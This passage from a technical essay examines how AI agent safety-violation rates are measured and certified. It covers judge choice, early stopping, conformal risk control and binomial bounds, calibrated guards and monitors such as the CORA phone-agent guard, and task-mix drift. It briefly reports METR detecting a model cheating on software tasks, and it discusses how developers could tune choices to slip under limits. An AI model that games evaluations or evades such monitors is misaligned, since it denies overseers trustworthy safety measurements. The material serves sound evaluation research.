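These were single answers to requests, not agent runs, and Zhang could not say which wording was the most accurate. The largest swing by category was 39.6 points, for requests about copyrighted text, where reasonable people also disagree about harm. Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a case in which a rule-based judge scored an attack as successful on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge scored it as successful on 64% and 36%.

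Switching to a more lenient judge may also be right. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges perform only slightly better than chance on average in tests with deliberate attacks, and their false positives often inflate the reported success of those attacks. A developer's published report may be identical whether the developer changed judges for this reason or to get under the limit.

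Random variation between runs gives the developer another choice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent set-ups ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in success rate. The variation remained even at temperature 0, which in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words. The study did not measure violations, but *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that small models' decisions to refuse harmful requests also changed with the random seed.

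Evaluators often have to exclude tasks, and the largest possible effect is easy to state. Epoch AI discloses on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it excluded 16 tasks, calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and expects a much smaller effect. Dropping unreadable judge outputs also excludes data, but less visibly. Zhang dropped 4.6% of all judgments because they were unreadable, a share almost as large as a 5% limit.

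How evaluators count disputed runs can affect a result more than anything else. METR (2026), which tests AI models independently, tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. R&D World reported that the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three estimates and considered none of them robust, but no rule would have required a developer to publish more than one.

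### Stopping when the result looks good

Of these choices, stopping early has the best-developed theory. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and checked it 200 times as results came in. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one error about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs, because each check added another chance of error.

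The remedy is an interval that stays valid at every check. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one for violation rates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured rate after n independent trials stays within

√( ln(2 · log₂(2n) / δ) / 2n )

of the true rate for every n at once. The developer can therefore stop whenever they like. But for δ = 0.05 and 200 tasks, the margin is 12 points, and it takes about 32,000 tasks to bring it down to one point. Much of this cost comes from the particular formula, which ignores the fact that rates near 5% vary less than rates near 50%. Tighter versions exist.

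Bayesian statisticians reject the premise that the reason for stopping a test matters. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that the posterior, the updated belief about the rate, depends only on the prior belief and the data. This requires tasks that represent a well-defined population, an agent whose behaviour stays the same throughout the test, and a prior that the reader accepts. A regulator who wants few unsafe configurations to pass, whatever the developer believed beforehand, still has to consider the stopping rule. Neither approach helps if the report gives only a figure such as "4.9%".

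### Looking for bunching across many reports

Comparing many reports might show whether authors made convenient choices, which a single report cannot. Social scientists have faced a similar problem for decades because journals prefer results with a p-value below 0.05. Published results bunch below that cutoff if researchers nudge their results past it or journals reject those that miss it. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) cites a psychology study that found a surprising number of results just below 0.05.

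The caliper test, introduced by Alan Gerber and Neil Malhotra in 2008, counts the results in a narrow band on either side of the cutoff. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) explains that the test needs few assumptions, but detects only a local jump and cannot estimate the total bias. A density test uses more of the data. It fits a smooth curve to the results on each side and checks whether the two curves meet at the cutoff.

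For a 5% safety limit, a caliper test could compare the number of reports with violation rates between 4.5% and 5% to the number with rates between 5% and 5.5%. If choices made to get under the limit make the lower group twice as large as the upper, the test needs about 60 reports across the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If a tenth of all reports fall between 4.5% and 5.5%, the test needs about 600 reports in total, all with the same limit and comparable definitions of a violation.

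Published tests have often had far fewer results to work with. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) tested the main result from each of 45 political science studies and got p-values between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on the width of the band. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) had only three estimates in its standard band, too few to show anything.

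Even a clear jump would not prove manipulation. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022) notes that true effects can produce a hump near a cutoff, so caliper tests can raise false alarms. It adds that some forms of selection are much harder to detect because they shift the whole distribution. *Evaluating Public Supports to the Investment Activities of Business Firms* (2020) found a jump among published estimates but did not regard it as proof.

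Safety limits are an even harder case, because honest optimisation puts configurations just below the limit. Developers also revise configurations that fail, so the failures may never appear in a report. Whole-number counts can also skew a caliper test, which compares the number of results just either side of a limit. With 200 tasks and a 5% limit, the band from 4.5% to 5.5% contains two passing counts, 9 and 10, and one failing count, 11. If all three were equally common, the test would find the two-to-one ratio it is meant to detect.

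No published study appears to have tested for bunching under a safety limit in AI evaluations. The nearest evidence comes from scores with no limit attached. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) ran six embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and sorting, with about 40 plausible prompts on each of 11 tasks. Most of the models had published scores above the median score from these prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development without meaning to game anything. The results support the idea that reported scores lean favourable, but six small models are not enough to establish how common this is, and none of the scores is a violation rate.

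Outsiders would also struggle to check individual reports. Moghadasi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers on how fully they described their evaluations, and the eight on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found third-party evaluations in only 8 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. A third party could rerun a configuration on fresh tasks to see whether it is over the limit, but the rerun would not show why, since the winner's curse and convenient choices by the developer can both cause an excess. To rule out convenient choices, the developer would have to commit to the judge, seeds, task list and stopping rule before seeing any results. Psychology already does something similar with registered reports, which journals accept based on their question and methods.

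### A fixed limit, a full curve or a price

Despite these problems, the main argument for a fixed limit is that anyone can tell whether a reported number exceeds it, and a regulator can act when it does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes this argument for limits on the computation used to train a model, which it considers quantifiable and objective. It rejects evaluations as the primary trigger because they cannot cover every risk. A violation rate is also much less objective than a count of computer operations because it depends on the judge prompt, so a limit of "at most 5%" amounts to 12 different rules under Zhang's 12 prompts.

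People also optimise against other fixed limits. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes techniques that make models more capable while using less training compute, which might keep them below the threshold for extra duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer who stayed below the threshold this way would comply with the limit but defeat its purpose, much as an agent would if its violations were few enough to meet a safety limit but catastrophic.

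An alternative is to publish the whole curve of success rate against violation rate, with intervals. Tong and colleagues do this for classifiers, drawing bands around the curve to account for sampling error. Readers can then see that violation rates of 4.9% and 5.1% are practically the same, and how much a stricter setting would lower the success rate. But someone still has to choose an operating point. Tong and colleagues intend their bands partly to help users choose the cap after looking at the data, which is convenient but dangerous when the user is a developer under pressure to release.

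The other alternative is to assign a penalty to each violation and maximise the value of completed tasks minus the total penalty. This removes the jump in reward at 5%, and the penalty for a wiped database can be a thousand times that for an unauthorised read. However, a penalty does not cap the violation rate. In the invented example, lowering it from 2 completed tasks per violation to 1.5 would move the developer from C to E and nearly double the violation rate. Someone has to justify the choice between 2 and 1.5, and the developer usually knows most about the harm violations cause and gains most from a low penalty.

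I would keep the fixed limit over either alternative, because only the limit can stop a release without further argument about values.

A limit works best when it specifies the judge, task list and stopping rule in advance, and when severe violations have a separate, much lower limit. Publishing the curve alongside the limit takes little work and shows how close to it the developer has chosen to operate.

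## Calibrating an operating point on held-out tasks

The winner's curse and the missing margin both cause problems when a developer chooses an operating point and judges it on the same tasks. The developer can address both by choosing on one set of tasks and judging on another, and by applying a rule that leaves room for sampling error.

### Splitting by task family

Before running anything, the developer splits the benchmark into three parts:

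- Development tasks, on which they write prompts, train the guard, read failures and drop weak configurations as often as they like.
- A calibration set, on which they run the remaining configurations and apply a rule fixed in advance. The rule either sets the guard's threshold or certifies configurations as being within the safety limit.
- Test tasks, on which they run the chosen operating point once and report the result.

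The test is useful even though the calibration rule comes with a guarantee, because the guarantee rests on assumptions that may be false and the chosen configuration's measured success rate is still inflated by the winner's curse. The test also gives a rough warning of a failed calibration. If the true violation rate were 5%, 16 or more violations in 200 test tasks would occur only 4.4% of the time, so a developer who finds 16 should look for a mistake. If they change the agent as a result, those 200 tasks become development tasks, and the next test needs new ones.

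Every task family has to stay in one part of the data split. A family is all the tasks built from the same template or problem, including repeated runs. For example, a benchmark might have ten versions of a refund task that differ only in the customer's name and the amount. If six are in the development set and four in the calibration set, a guard rule written for the six will probably work on the four. The calibration then measures how the guard handles refunds it was built for, and the measured violation rate will be lower than the rate on new tasks.

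Gao found this kind of overlap in a public data set for predicting whether a model will refuse a request. Of the 969 requests in the test set, 207 also appeared in the training set. The overlap mattered little there. A monitor set for 5% false alarms caught 71.9% of refusals in the whole test set and 70.7% among the 762 new requests. The gap could be much larger for a guard that a developer has patched task by task.

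Repeated runs also make the calibration set look bigger than it is, even when they all fall within it. If 200 runs consist of 20 families with ten runs each, and all the runs in a family behave alike, the developer has only 20 independent units. With no violations in any of the 200 runs, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 13.9%, compared with 1.5% for 200 independent tasks.

The simplest solution is to count one run per family. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) does this when calibrating a rule for withholding a language model's answers to mathematics problems. The steps within a solution can depend on each other in any way, because the family is the unit.

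### Four rules on the same 200 tasks

The naive rule used so far compares V/n directly with the safety limit L, where V is the number of calibration tasks with a violation and n is the total number of calibration tasks. With 200 independent tasks and a limit of 5%, the rule allows up to 10 violations.

Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a small correction. The measured rate V/n must satisfy

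n/(n + 1) · V/n + 1/(n + 1) ≤ L

This is the same as (V + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ L. In effect, the developer adds one imaginary task and counts it as a violation. With 200 tasks, V + 1 cannot exceed 10.05, so the rule allows at most 9 violations.

An exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound instead uses the probability of seeing so few violations if the true rate were right at the limit. At a true rate of 5%, the chance of 4 or fewer violations in 200 tasks is 2.6%, and the chance of 5 or fewer is 6.2%. A developer who accepts at most a 5% chance (δ) of certifying an unsafe configuration can therefore allow up to 4 violations.

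That calculation covers one configuration. If ten configurations had true rates just above 5% and each ran on its own 200 tasks, at least one would pass about 23% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates, so each of the ten has to pass at 0.5%. Each can then have at most 2 violations, because the chance of 2 or fewer is 0.2% and the chance of 3 or fewer is 0.9%. The correction remains valid when all ten configurations run on the same tasks.

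| Rule | Violations allowed in 200 tasks | Average true rate of a guard loosened as far as the rule allows | Chance that this true rate is above 5% | Chance that a configuration with a true rate of 3% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10 | 5.5% | 58% | 96% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 5.0% | 45% | 92% |
| Exact 95% bound | 4 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 28% |
| Exact bound, Bonferroni for ten | 2 | 1.5% | 0.2% | 6% |

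The two middle columns of rates assume that the developer can adjust the guard's threshold continuously and that loosening it never reduces violations. Then the exact bound needs no correction for the number of thresholds tried, because choosing a threshold with a true violation rate above 5% depends on a single event. The calibration set must have 4 or fewer violations at the threshold where the true rate is exactly 5%, which has a probability of 2.6%.

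A configuration with a true violation rate of 3% is well within the limit, but the exact bound rejects it 72% of the time (last column). The calibration set would need about 650 tasks to give this configuration an 80% chance of passing. With 200 tasks, only configurations with a true rate of about 1.5% or less have at least that chance.

The stricter rules change the choice among the invented configurations A to E when their 200 tasks serve as the calibration set. With five candidates, the Bonferroni correction tests each at the 1% level, which allows at most 3 violations. A has 3 and passes, but C, the earlier choice, has 9 and fails. Choosing A instead of C lowers the certified success rate from 71% to 56%. If C's true violation rate is 4.5%, the developer would need roughly 18,600 tasks for an 80% chance of certifying it at the 1% level. An operating point just under the limit may therefore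 be safe, but almost no developer could run enough tasks to show it.

### What conformal risk control guarantees

The 45% in the table is consistent with conformal risk control, which guarantees only an average. If many developers each drew a calibration set, applied the rule and ran the agent on one new task, at most 5% of those new tasks would contain a violation. Some developers would have true rates of 3% and others 7%. The exact bound guarantees that each developer's true rate is within the limit with a probability of at least 95% over the draw of the calibration set.

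A guarantee that holds on average suits an operator who calibrates hundreds of guards, such as one per customer, and cares about total harm. A developer releasing one agent calibrates only once, and the resulting risk may exceed the average. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of guarantee and recommends the high-probability version when a single violation would do serious harm and there is enough calibration data.

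Chen and Li set a target of wrong submissions on at most 6.5% of all problems. With Qwen3-8B, the rate was 5.8% on 300 test problems from one source and 7.1% on 500 from another. The second rate is over the target, but a small excess like this is compatible with the guarantee, which applies to the average.

The proof is short and shows which assumptions the method needs. A developer who could see the n calibration tasks and the next task together could choose the loosest threshold at which at most a share L of the n + 1 tasks had violations. If the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next task is as likely as any other to be among the violations, so its chance of a violation is at most L. The real developer can't see the next task and counts it as a violation, so they choose a threshold at least as strict. If a stricter threshold never adds violations,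 the chance at that threshold is also at most L.

This calibration requires the loss to be monotone in the threshold. In *Taming Variability*, Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ensure this by defining the loss as the product of whether the system acts at a given threshold and a fixed judgement of whether acting would be bad. Tightening the threshold can stop the system from acting but can't make it start, so the loss never increases.

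Monotonicity is less safe to assume for an agent that works through a whole task, because a blocked action changes everything that follows. An agent that replans after a block, as in *NOMOS*, may end up committing a worse violation. The same task could then contain a violation under a strict guard but not under a loose one. A developer can make the loss monotone by running every task at each threshold and counting a violation if one occurred at that threshold or any stricter one, but this multiplies the number of runs.

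The violation rate here is a share of all tasks, including those the guard stopped, but an operator might prefer to limit the share among tasks the agent actually carried out. Balaji (2026) points out in *Certified by Abstention* that conformal risk control does not directly apply to this second rate, because it is not monotone. A stricter threshold may remove mostly safe cases and leave a higher proportion of unsafe ones. The two rates can also differ greatly. In Chen and Li's results, 5.8% of all problems had wrong submissions and only about 17% had correct ones, so about a quarter of the submitted answers were wrong.

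Calibration still needs many families even if repeated runs are averaged. Pang and colleagues give a version of conformal risk control for batches, in which n in the correction 1/(n + 1) is the number of batches. If each of the 20 families, with ten runs each, is a batch, the correction is 1/21, which takes up 4.8 points of the 5-point limit. Even one violation in the 200 runs is then too many. Mistaking the runs for independent tasks would make the same formula allow 9.

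### The smallest calibration set that can certify anything

The best possible calibration result is no violations at all. If the true rate were L, the chance of seeing none in m independent tasks would be (1 − L)^m. A certificate requires this chance to be at most δ:

(1 − L)^m ≤ δ, so m ≥ log δ / log(1 − L)

The inequality reverses because log(1 − L) is negative. For L = δ = 5%, the bound is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so the developer needs 59 tasks.

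| Safety limit | Tasks needed with no violations, 95% confidence | The same, with Bonferroni for ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 51 |
| 5% | 59 | 104 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 |

For small limits L, the first column is close to 3/L. Conformal risk control needs fewer tasks, since (0 + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 5% holds once n reaches 19, but a result from 19 tasks is weak evidence about the agent the developer is about to release.

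These minimums assume no violations, but a realistic calibration set has some. Balaji calculates that certifying a 10% error limit with 90% confidence and 20 candidates takes 51 cases if none have errors, but about 195 if 5% do.

In a study of agents using customer-management software, Gao tried to certify a monitor's false-alarm rate but had too little calibration data. A 10% limit required at least 29 independent task templates with safe runs, and the calibration set had only 23. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms, which could be misreported as a false-alarm rate of zero.

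### Certifying several configurations at once

Changing most parts of a configuration, such as the model or the prompt, can either raise or lower violations, so a developer comparing such changes needs a method without the monotone requirement. Learn then Test, also from Angelopoulos and colleagues, works for any finite list of candidates. For each candidate, the developer tests the hypothesis that its true violation rate is above L by calculating a p-value, the chance of V or fewer violations if the rate were exactly L. The developer then certifies the candidates whose p-values are small enough after a correction for testing several.

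With probability at least 1 − δ, no certified candidate is over the limit. Because this guarantee covers all certified candidates together, the developer can choose the one that completes the most tasks, even when using the calibration results to compare them.

Bonferroni is the simplest correction, but it is often stricter than necessary. Fixed-sequence testing avoids splitting δ among the candidates by ordering them beforehand. The developer tests the first candidate at the full 5%, moves to the next only if it passes, and stops at the first failure. This procedure can certify an unsafe candidate only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This guarantee holds even if the candidates don't become steadily riskier, because the order affects only how many get certified.

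Suppose ten guard settings, ordered from strict to loose on the development tasks, have these violation counts on the 200 calibration tasks: 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7, 9. Bonferroni allows at most 2 violations per setting and certifies the first four settings. Fixed-sequence testing allows at most 4 and certifies the first seven. If the developer had put the setting with 6 violations first, fixed-sequence testing would have certified none.

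When a safety limit covers all tasks, the strictest setting is a natural place to start testing, because it should have the fewest violations. But when the limit is on the share of accepted cases that are wrong, the strictest setting may accept too few cases to certify anything. Balaji therefore uses the development data to find a setting that should accept enough cases, and starts there. Across 21 pairs of a model and a correctness score, with the target at three quarters of each model's usual error rate, this accepted an average of 16% of answers, compared with 5% for a Bonferroni rule. Starting at the minimum number of accepted cases needed for certification was a mistake, since a single error then ended the sequence. Balaji mostly started at two to four times that number.

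Developers often have more than one limit. They might allow violations in 5% of tasks but severe violations, such as deleted user data, in only 1%. A configuration then has a p-value for each limit, and the larger one has to pass. Developers don't need to divide δ between the limits, because a configuration that breaks either limit can be certified only if the test for that limit wrongly passes it.

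In Pareto Testing, which Bracha Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues proposed in 2022, the developer splits the calibration data in two. They use the first half to estimate all the rates, keep only the configurations on the frontier, and order them by how likely each seems to meet every limit. They then run fixed-sequence testing in that order on the second half. Dominated configurations are not in the sequence, so they cannot end it early. Schirmer and colleagues suggest Pareto Testing for monitors with a separate threshold at each step, where the number of threshold combinations quickly becomes large.

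Testing operating points in a better order does not make up for having too few tasks. Even with no severe violations in 200 tasks, the 95% upper bound on their rate is 1.5%. Meeting the 1% limit takes at least 299 tasks without a severe violation, not counting the half of the data that Pareto Testing uses to choose the order.

### CORA: a calibrated guard for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent that operates a phone. The agent proposes a tap, swipe or piece of text, and a guard gives that action a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the action itself. If the score is at or below the threshold, the phone executes the action. Otherwise a second model decides whether to abort, ask the user or send the agent back to reconsider. The system fixes the user's goal at the start and treats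 text on the screen as untrusted.

The loss for one step is 1 if the guard lets a harmful action through, and 0 otherwise. For a fixed set of proposed actions, this loss is monotone in the threshold. Feng and colleagues kept runs that shared a task template or starting seed in the same part of the data, which prevents the leaks described above.

Calibration with a limit of 5% gave a threshold of 0.952. On 1,075 held-out steps, the guard let through 89.95% of actions, including harmful actions on 26 steps (2.42%). Feng and colleagues compare this with five fixed thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, which let through 85.77% to 89.02% of actions and had harm rates of 0.56% to 1.86%. They describe the calibrated threshold as the best on coverage, but it is also looser than all five fixed thresholds. Setting 0.952 by hand would have given the same result, because calibration only selects a threshold and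 does not improve the guard's trade-off between coverage and harm. Fixing the user's goal did improve that trade-off, reducing executed harm from 5.58% to 1.30% at a threshold of 0.7.

The paper also reports a result over the limit. In a comparison of two designs for the second model, the system at the same threshold of 0.952 had an executed-harm rate of 5.67% and let through 93.30% of actions. Over 1,075 steps, that is 36 more executed actions than before and 35 more harmful ones. The increase is probably due to the count including actions that the guard stopped and the second model then released. If so, nearly all of those releases were harmful. The guarantee covers only the threshold, so the developer has to calibrate the guard together with any component that can overrule it.

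The 5% limit also applies to steps rather than tasks. At 2.42% per step, a ten-step task has a 22% chance of at least one harmful action if steps are independent. Keeping a task's steps together when splitting the data does not solve this, because the calibration formula still counts each step as a separate observation. A user who sets the limit to 5% and expects a harmful action in one task out of twenty could greatly underestimate the risk.

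The paper's "goal achievement rate" of 79.80% on 150 harmful tasks is the share of steps that the system executed, so it doesn't show how much the guard reduced task success. On 20 ordinary tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone use, the agent completed 8 tasks with the guard and 6 without it. A difference of two tasks is well within chance, so the comparison can rule out only a large loss. Better evidence comes from 150 benign tasks that Feng and colleagues wrote themselves, where only 0.42% of steps went to the second model.

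The guarded system showed no reduction in harmful actions on this benchmark. On the 150 harmful tasks, 4.37% of its steps were executed harmful actions, compared with 3.58% for the unguarded agent. The guarded system executed a far larger share of its steps, which may explain the difference.

### Calibrated monitors for text as it appears

Schirmer and colleagues tested calibrated thresholds on language models that write text without using tools. A second model scores the output for safety after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. An alarm at any step counts against the whole output, so the unit is already the full sequence rather than the individual step.

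Their main experiments limited the false-alarm rate, the share of safe outputs that the monitor interrupts. They set the threshold by conformal risk control or by a high-probability bound, and compared both approaches with two versions of e-valuator, a more elaborate method that trains a separate estimator for each step. In the mathematics experiment, the monitors checked for wrong solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and by Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. In two other experiments, they checked for harmful text.

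Both simple thresholds kept false alarms within the target at every level tested. One version of e-valuator exceeded the target for Mistral-7B at 5% and 10%, although its guarantee is nominally the strictest. Conformal risk control caught more bad outputs than the high-probability bound, as expected, because it can use more of the false-alarm allowance. On the mathematics problems, both thresholds raised their alarms about halfway through the wrong solutions they caught. The e-valuators caught more wrong solutions but much later, which matters if the aim is to stop an output before a user has read it.

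The quality of the score mattered more than the calibration method. The monitors caught nearly everything in one set of harmful texts when they used a scoring model trained for the purpose. They caught less than 80% when they used a general-purpose safety classifier on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. For Mistral-7B's solutions, replacing the scoring model with Mistral-7B's own word probabilities cut detection from over 90% to about 50%, at a false-alarm target of 30%. The false-alarm guarantee held in all these cases, but it only limits how many good outputs the monitor interrupts, not how many bad ones it misses.

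The same method can limit missed detections instead. Schirmer and colleagues showed that this works too, but it produces many false alarms when the target missed-detection rate is low. This guarantee suits a safety limit better, but it has to be calibrated on unsafe examples, and good models produce few. Certifying a missed-detection rate of 5% requires 59 wrong solutions, which would take about 590 problems to collect at Claude Haiku's error rate. For an agent that commits violations in 2% of tasks, collecting 59 violations would take about 3,000 tasks.

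### When a certificate is impossible or means little

Some limits are out of reach for any calibration method, because the agent commits too many violations. Let μ be its violation rate without a guard, and suppose that the guard lets through a share p of the tasks, of which at most a share L may contain violations. Even if every task that it stops would have contained a violation, μ can be at most Lp + (1 − p). Rearranging gives

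share of tasks stopped ≥ (μ − L)/(1 − L)

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this formula as a check before any calibration. If an agent commits violations in 20% of tasks and the limit is 5% of the tasks it carries out, the guard must stop at least 15.8% of all tasks. That minimum assumes the guard never stops a safe task, so a real guard must stop more. A developer who can't accept stopping that many tasks needs a better agent, and can find this out from a rough estimate of μ.

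Kotte then tried to certify language models on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering questions, in 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and target. At strict targets, a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 of them, a bound that accounts for variance certified 72, and one based on a betting argument certified 80. Certification failed mostly because the models were wrong too often. Average error rates on the extraction and question-answering tasks ranged from 36% to 80%, far above the 10% that Kotte used as a main target.

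A loose bound can still waste a lot of data. With no violations and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality requires 600 tasks to certify a limit of 5%, ten times as many as the exact binomial bound. The exact bound applies here because each task either contains a violation or doesn't, and Balaji notes that no other non-randomised bound on the count is tighter. It is unavailable for Kotte's losses, which include partial errors such as finding three names out of four.

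Certificates can also be valid and still mislead. Suppose all of a developer's configurations have a true violation rate of 7%. Each has about a 0.14% chance of passing with 4 or fewer violations in 200 tasks, which is well below the 5% that a 95% guarantee allows, but every certificate the developer obtains is wrong.

More generally, Balaji points out that if a method wrongly certifies with probability at most δ and issues a certificate with probability P, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as δ/P. With δ = 5% and P = 10%, up to half of the certificates could be wrong. In simulations with known error rates, a standard method wrongly certified at most 0.3% of the time. In one setting, it issued a certificate in only 0.4% of calibration draws, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. For most of the wrong certificates, the true error rate was only 4% to 12% above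 the target in relative terms, which would mean an error rate of about 5.5% for a target of 5%.

Low values of P are normal with small calibration sets. Balaji tested seven open models on school mathematics, with 67 to 158 calibration problems each. With the target error rate set at three quarters of the model's usual rate, the standard method issued a certificate in at most 10% of draws for 15 of the 21 pairs of model and score. More data helps only if the score is good. In Balaji's simulations, a score with an AUROC of 0.76 usually led to a certificate with about 200 calibration problems or more, and the certified threshold accepted half of the answers with about 500. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems were not enough for the threshold to accept half.

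Balaji recommends reporting P next to the certificate. A developer can estimate P before paying for any calibration labels, by simulating the procedure with error rates and score quality taken from the development tasks. Balaji's forecasts were off by 10 percentage points on average but ranked the 21 pairs fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.70). The developer should also disclose how many calibration sets they have used, because someone who draws a fresh set after each failure will eventually get a certificate for almost anything. Even a certificate issued on the first attempt is valid only if new tasks come from the same source as the calibration set, and that condition failed for one of Gao's certified thresholds.

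## How different tasks and users move the frontier

In deployment, users may bring a different mix of tasks than in calibration, and the agent may behave differently on tasks of the same type. Either change shifts the success and violation rates of every configuration, and therefore the safety-success frontier. This frontier drift can cause a configuration to exceed the safety limit even though its settings haven't changed.

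The effect of a different mix is easy to calculate. If a share w_k of tasks belongs to type k, and a configuration commits violations in a share v_k of the tasks of that type, its overall violation rate is

V = Σ w_k · v_k, summed over all types

### One choice under two mixes of tasks

In this invented example, the developer of an office assistant compares two configurations, A and B (unrelated to the earlier A to E), under a limit of 5%.

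| Task type | Share of benchmark | Share of deployment | A's violation rate | B's violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and summarising | 70% | 40% | 2% | 3% |
| Editing files | 20% | 35% | 8% | 5% |
| Sending, paying or deleting | 10% | 25% | 14% | 7% |
| **Overall, benchmark shares** | | | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| **Overall, deployment shares** | | | 7.1% | 4.7% |

With the benchmark's mix of tasks, A's rate is 0.70 × 2% + 0.20 × 8% + 0.10 × 14% = 4.4%. Both configurations are within the limit, and A completes 72% of the benchmark tasks compared with 66% for B, so the developer chooses A. In deployment, neither configuration behaves any worse on a given type of task than it did in testing, but users ask for far more editing and sending than the benchmark included. With the deployment mix, A's rate is 7.1% and B's is 4.7%, so only B is within the limit.

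A developer who doesn't yet know the deployment shares can work out how much the task mix can change before each configuration reaches 5%. If editing stays at 20% of tasks and the riskiest type grows at the expense of reading, A reaches 5% when the riskiest type makes up 15% of tasks, while B reaches it only at 40%. The benchmark totals of 4.4% and 3.8% barely show this difference.

Success rates are weighted sums too, so the 72% and 66% will also change. If users' tasks are harder than the benchmark's, both will fall, and A's lead may shrink or grow. The developer needs success rates by task type to find out which.

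Choosing the configuration by task type may also work better than using either one for everything. If the system runs A on reading tasks and B on everything else, the violation rate in deployment is 0.40 × 2% + 0.35 × 5% + 0.25 × 7% = 4.3%. This is lower than B's rate, and the combination also completes more tasks than B if A is better at reading tasks. However, the system has to recognise the task type before it acts, and if it mistakes a payment for a reading task, it uses the riskier configuration.

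### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Replacing one set of shares with another is called reweighting. It requires an estimate of the deployment shares, perhaps from records of what users ask for, but no new agent runs. The result is noisier than the original estimate because it depends more on the task types that the benchmark covered least. With 1,000 benchmark tasks, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points for A's original 4.4%, 1.1 for its reweighted 7.1%, and 0.9 for B's reweighted 4.7%. B is probably the better choice, but this estimate is far from sufficient to certify it.

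Write w′ and v′ for the shares and rates in deployment. The total change in a configuration's violation rate is then

V′ − V = Σ (w′_k − w_k) · v_k + Σ w′_k · (v′_k − v_k)

Reweighting fully corrects for the first sum, which is the effect of the new mix, but not at all for the second, which is the effect of different behaviour within each task type. In the example, "sending" might mean one email to a colleague in the benchmark and a message to 400 customers in real use. B is only 0.3 points below the limit and a quarter of deployment tasks involve sending, so B would exceed the limit if its violation rate on those tasks rose from 7% to just over 8.2%.

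Finer types help because splitting "sending" into single and bulk messages moves some of the second sum into the first. But each new type needs enough benchmark tasks of its own, and reweighting cannot account for a type that the benchmark lacks. If 2% of deployment tasks were of such a type, B's overall rate could be anywhere between 4.6% and 6.6%.

A general bound covers both sums, but it is usually too loose to help. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies it to calibrated guards. The violation rate on new data can exceed the old rate by at most the total variation distance between the two datasets, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event. In the example, where only the shares change, the distance is (30 + 15 + 15)/2 = 30 points. The bound therefore allows A's violation rate to be up to 34.4%, though the true rate is 7.1%.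 Rahman and colleagues say the bound is useful only when the distance is known or tightly bounded, and treat it mainly as a reason to recalibrate.

The developer could instead set a separate limit for each task type. If a configuration's violation rate is at most 5% on every type, it is at most 5% under any mix of them. Rahman and colleagues show that an overall limit α, by contrast, permits a violation rate of up to α/w on a type that makes up a share w of tasks, so a 5% limit allows up to 50% on a type that makes up a tenth of them. Limits by type need much more data, because certifying 5% on each of three types takes at least 59 tasks of each without a violation, or 177 in total, compared with 59 for the overall rate. Neither A nor B would be likely to pass, since both have true rates above 5% on the riskiest type.

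### Frozen thresholds on new data

A frozen threshold is one that a developer sets on one dataset and applies unchanged to another. Several 2026 studies tested such thresholds, with results ranging from nearly perfect transfer to complete failure.

Gao calibrated monitors on 100 independent safe cases from AgentDojo and tested them on cases built from different user tasks. The limit on false alarms was 10%, and calibration gave an upper bound of 8.9% on the false-alarm rate of a monitor that used the model's internal activations. In testing, that monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 safe cases, or 18.7%. A monitor that used the visible text and another that used both sources each raised false alarms in 15 cases, or 20.0%. If the test cases had come from the same source as the calibration cases, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred only 0.17% of the time.

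This failure is striking because the benchmark, the agent's model and the type of attack all stayed the same. The 0.17% assumes that cases are independent, but AgentDojo pairs each user task with several planted instructions. Cases that share a user task may resemble each other, so chance may explain more of the excess than calculated. Gao also counted a case as a false alarm if the monitor reacted to any safe attempt among ten, so the rates do not apply to an agent that runs each task once.

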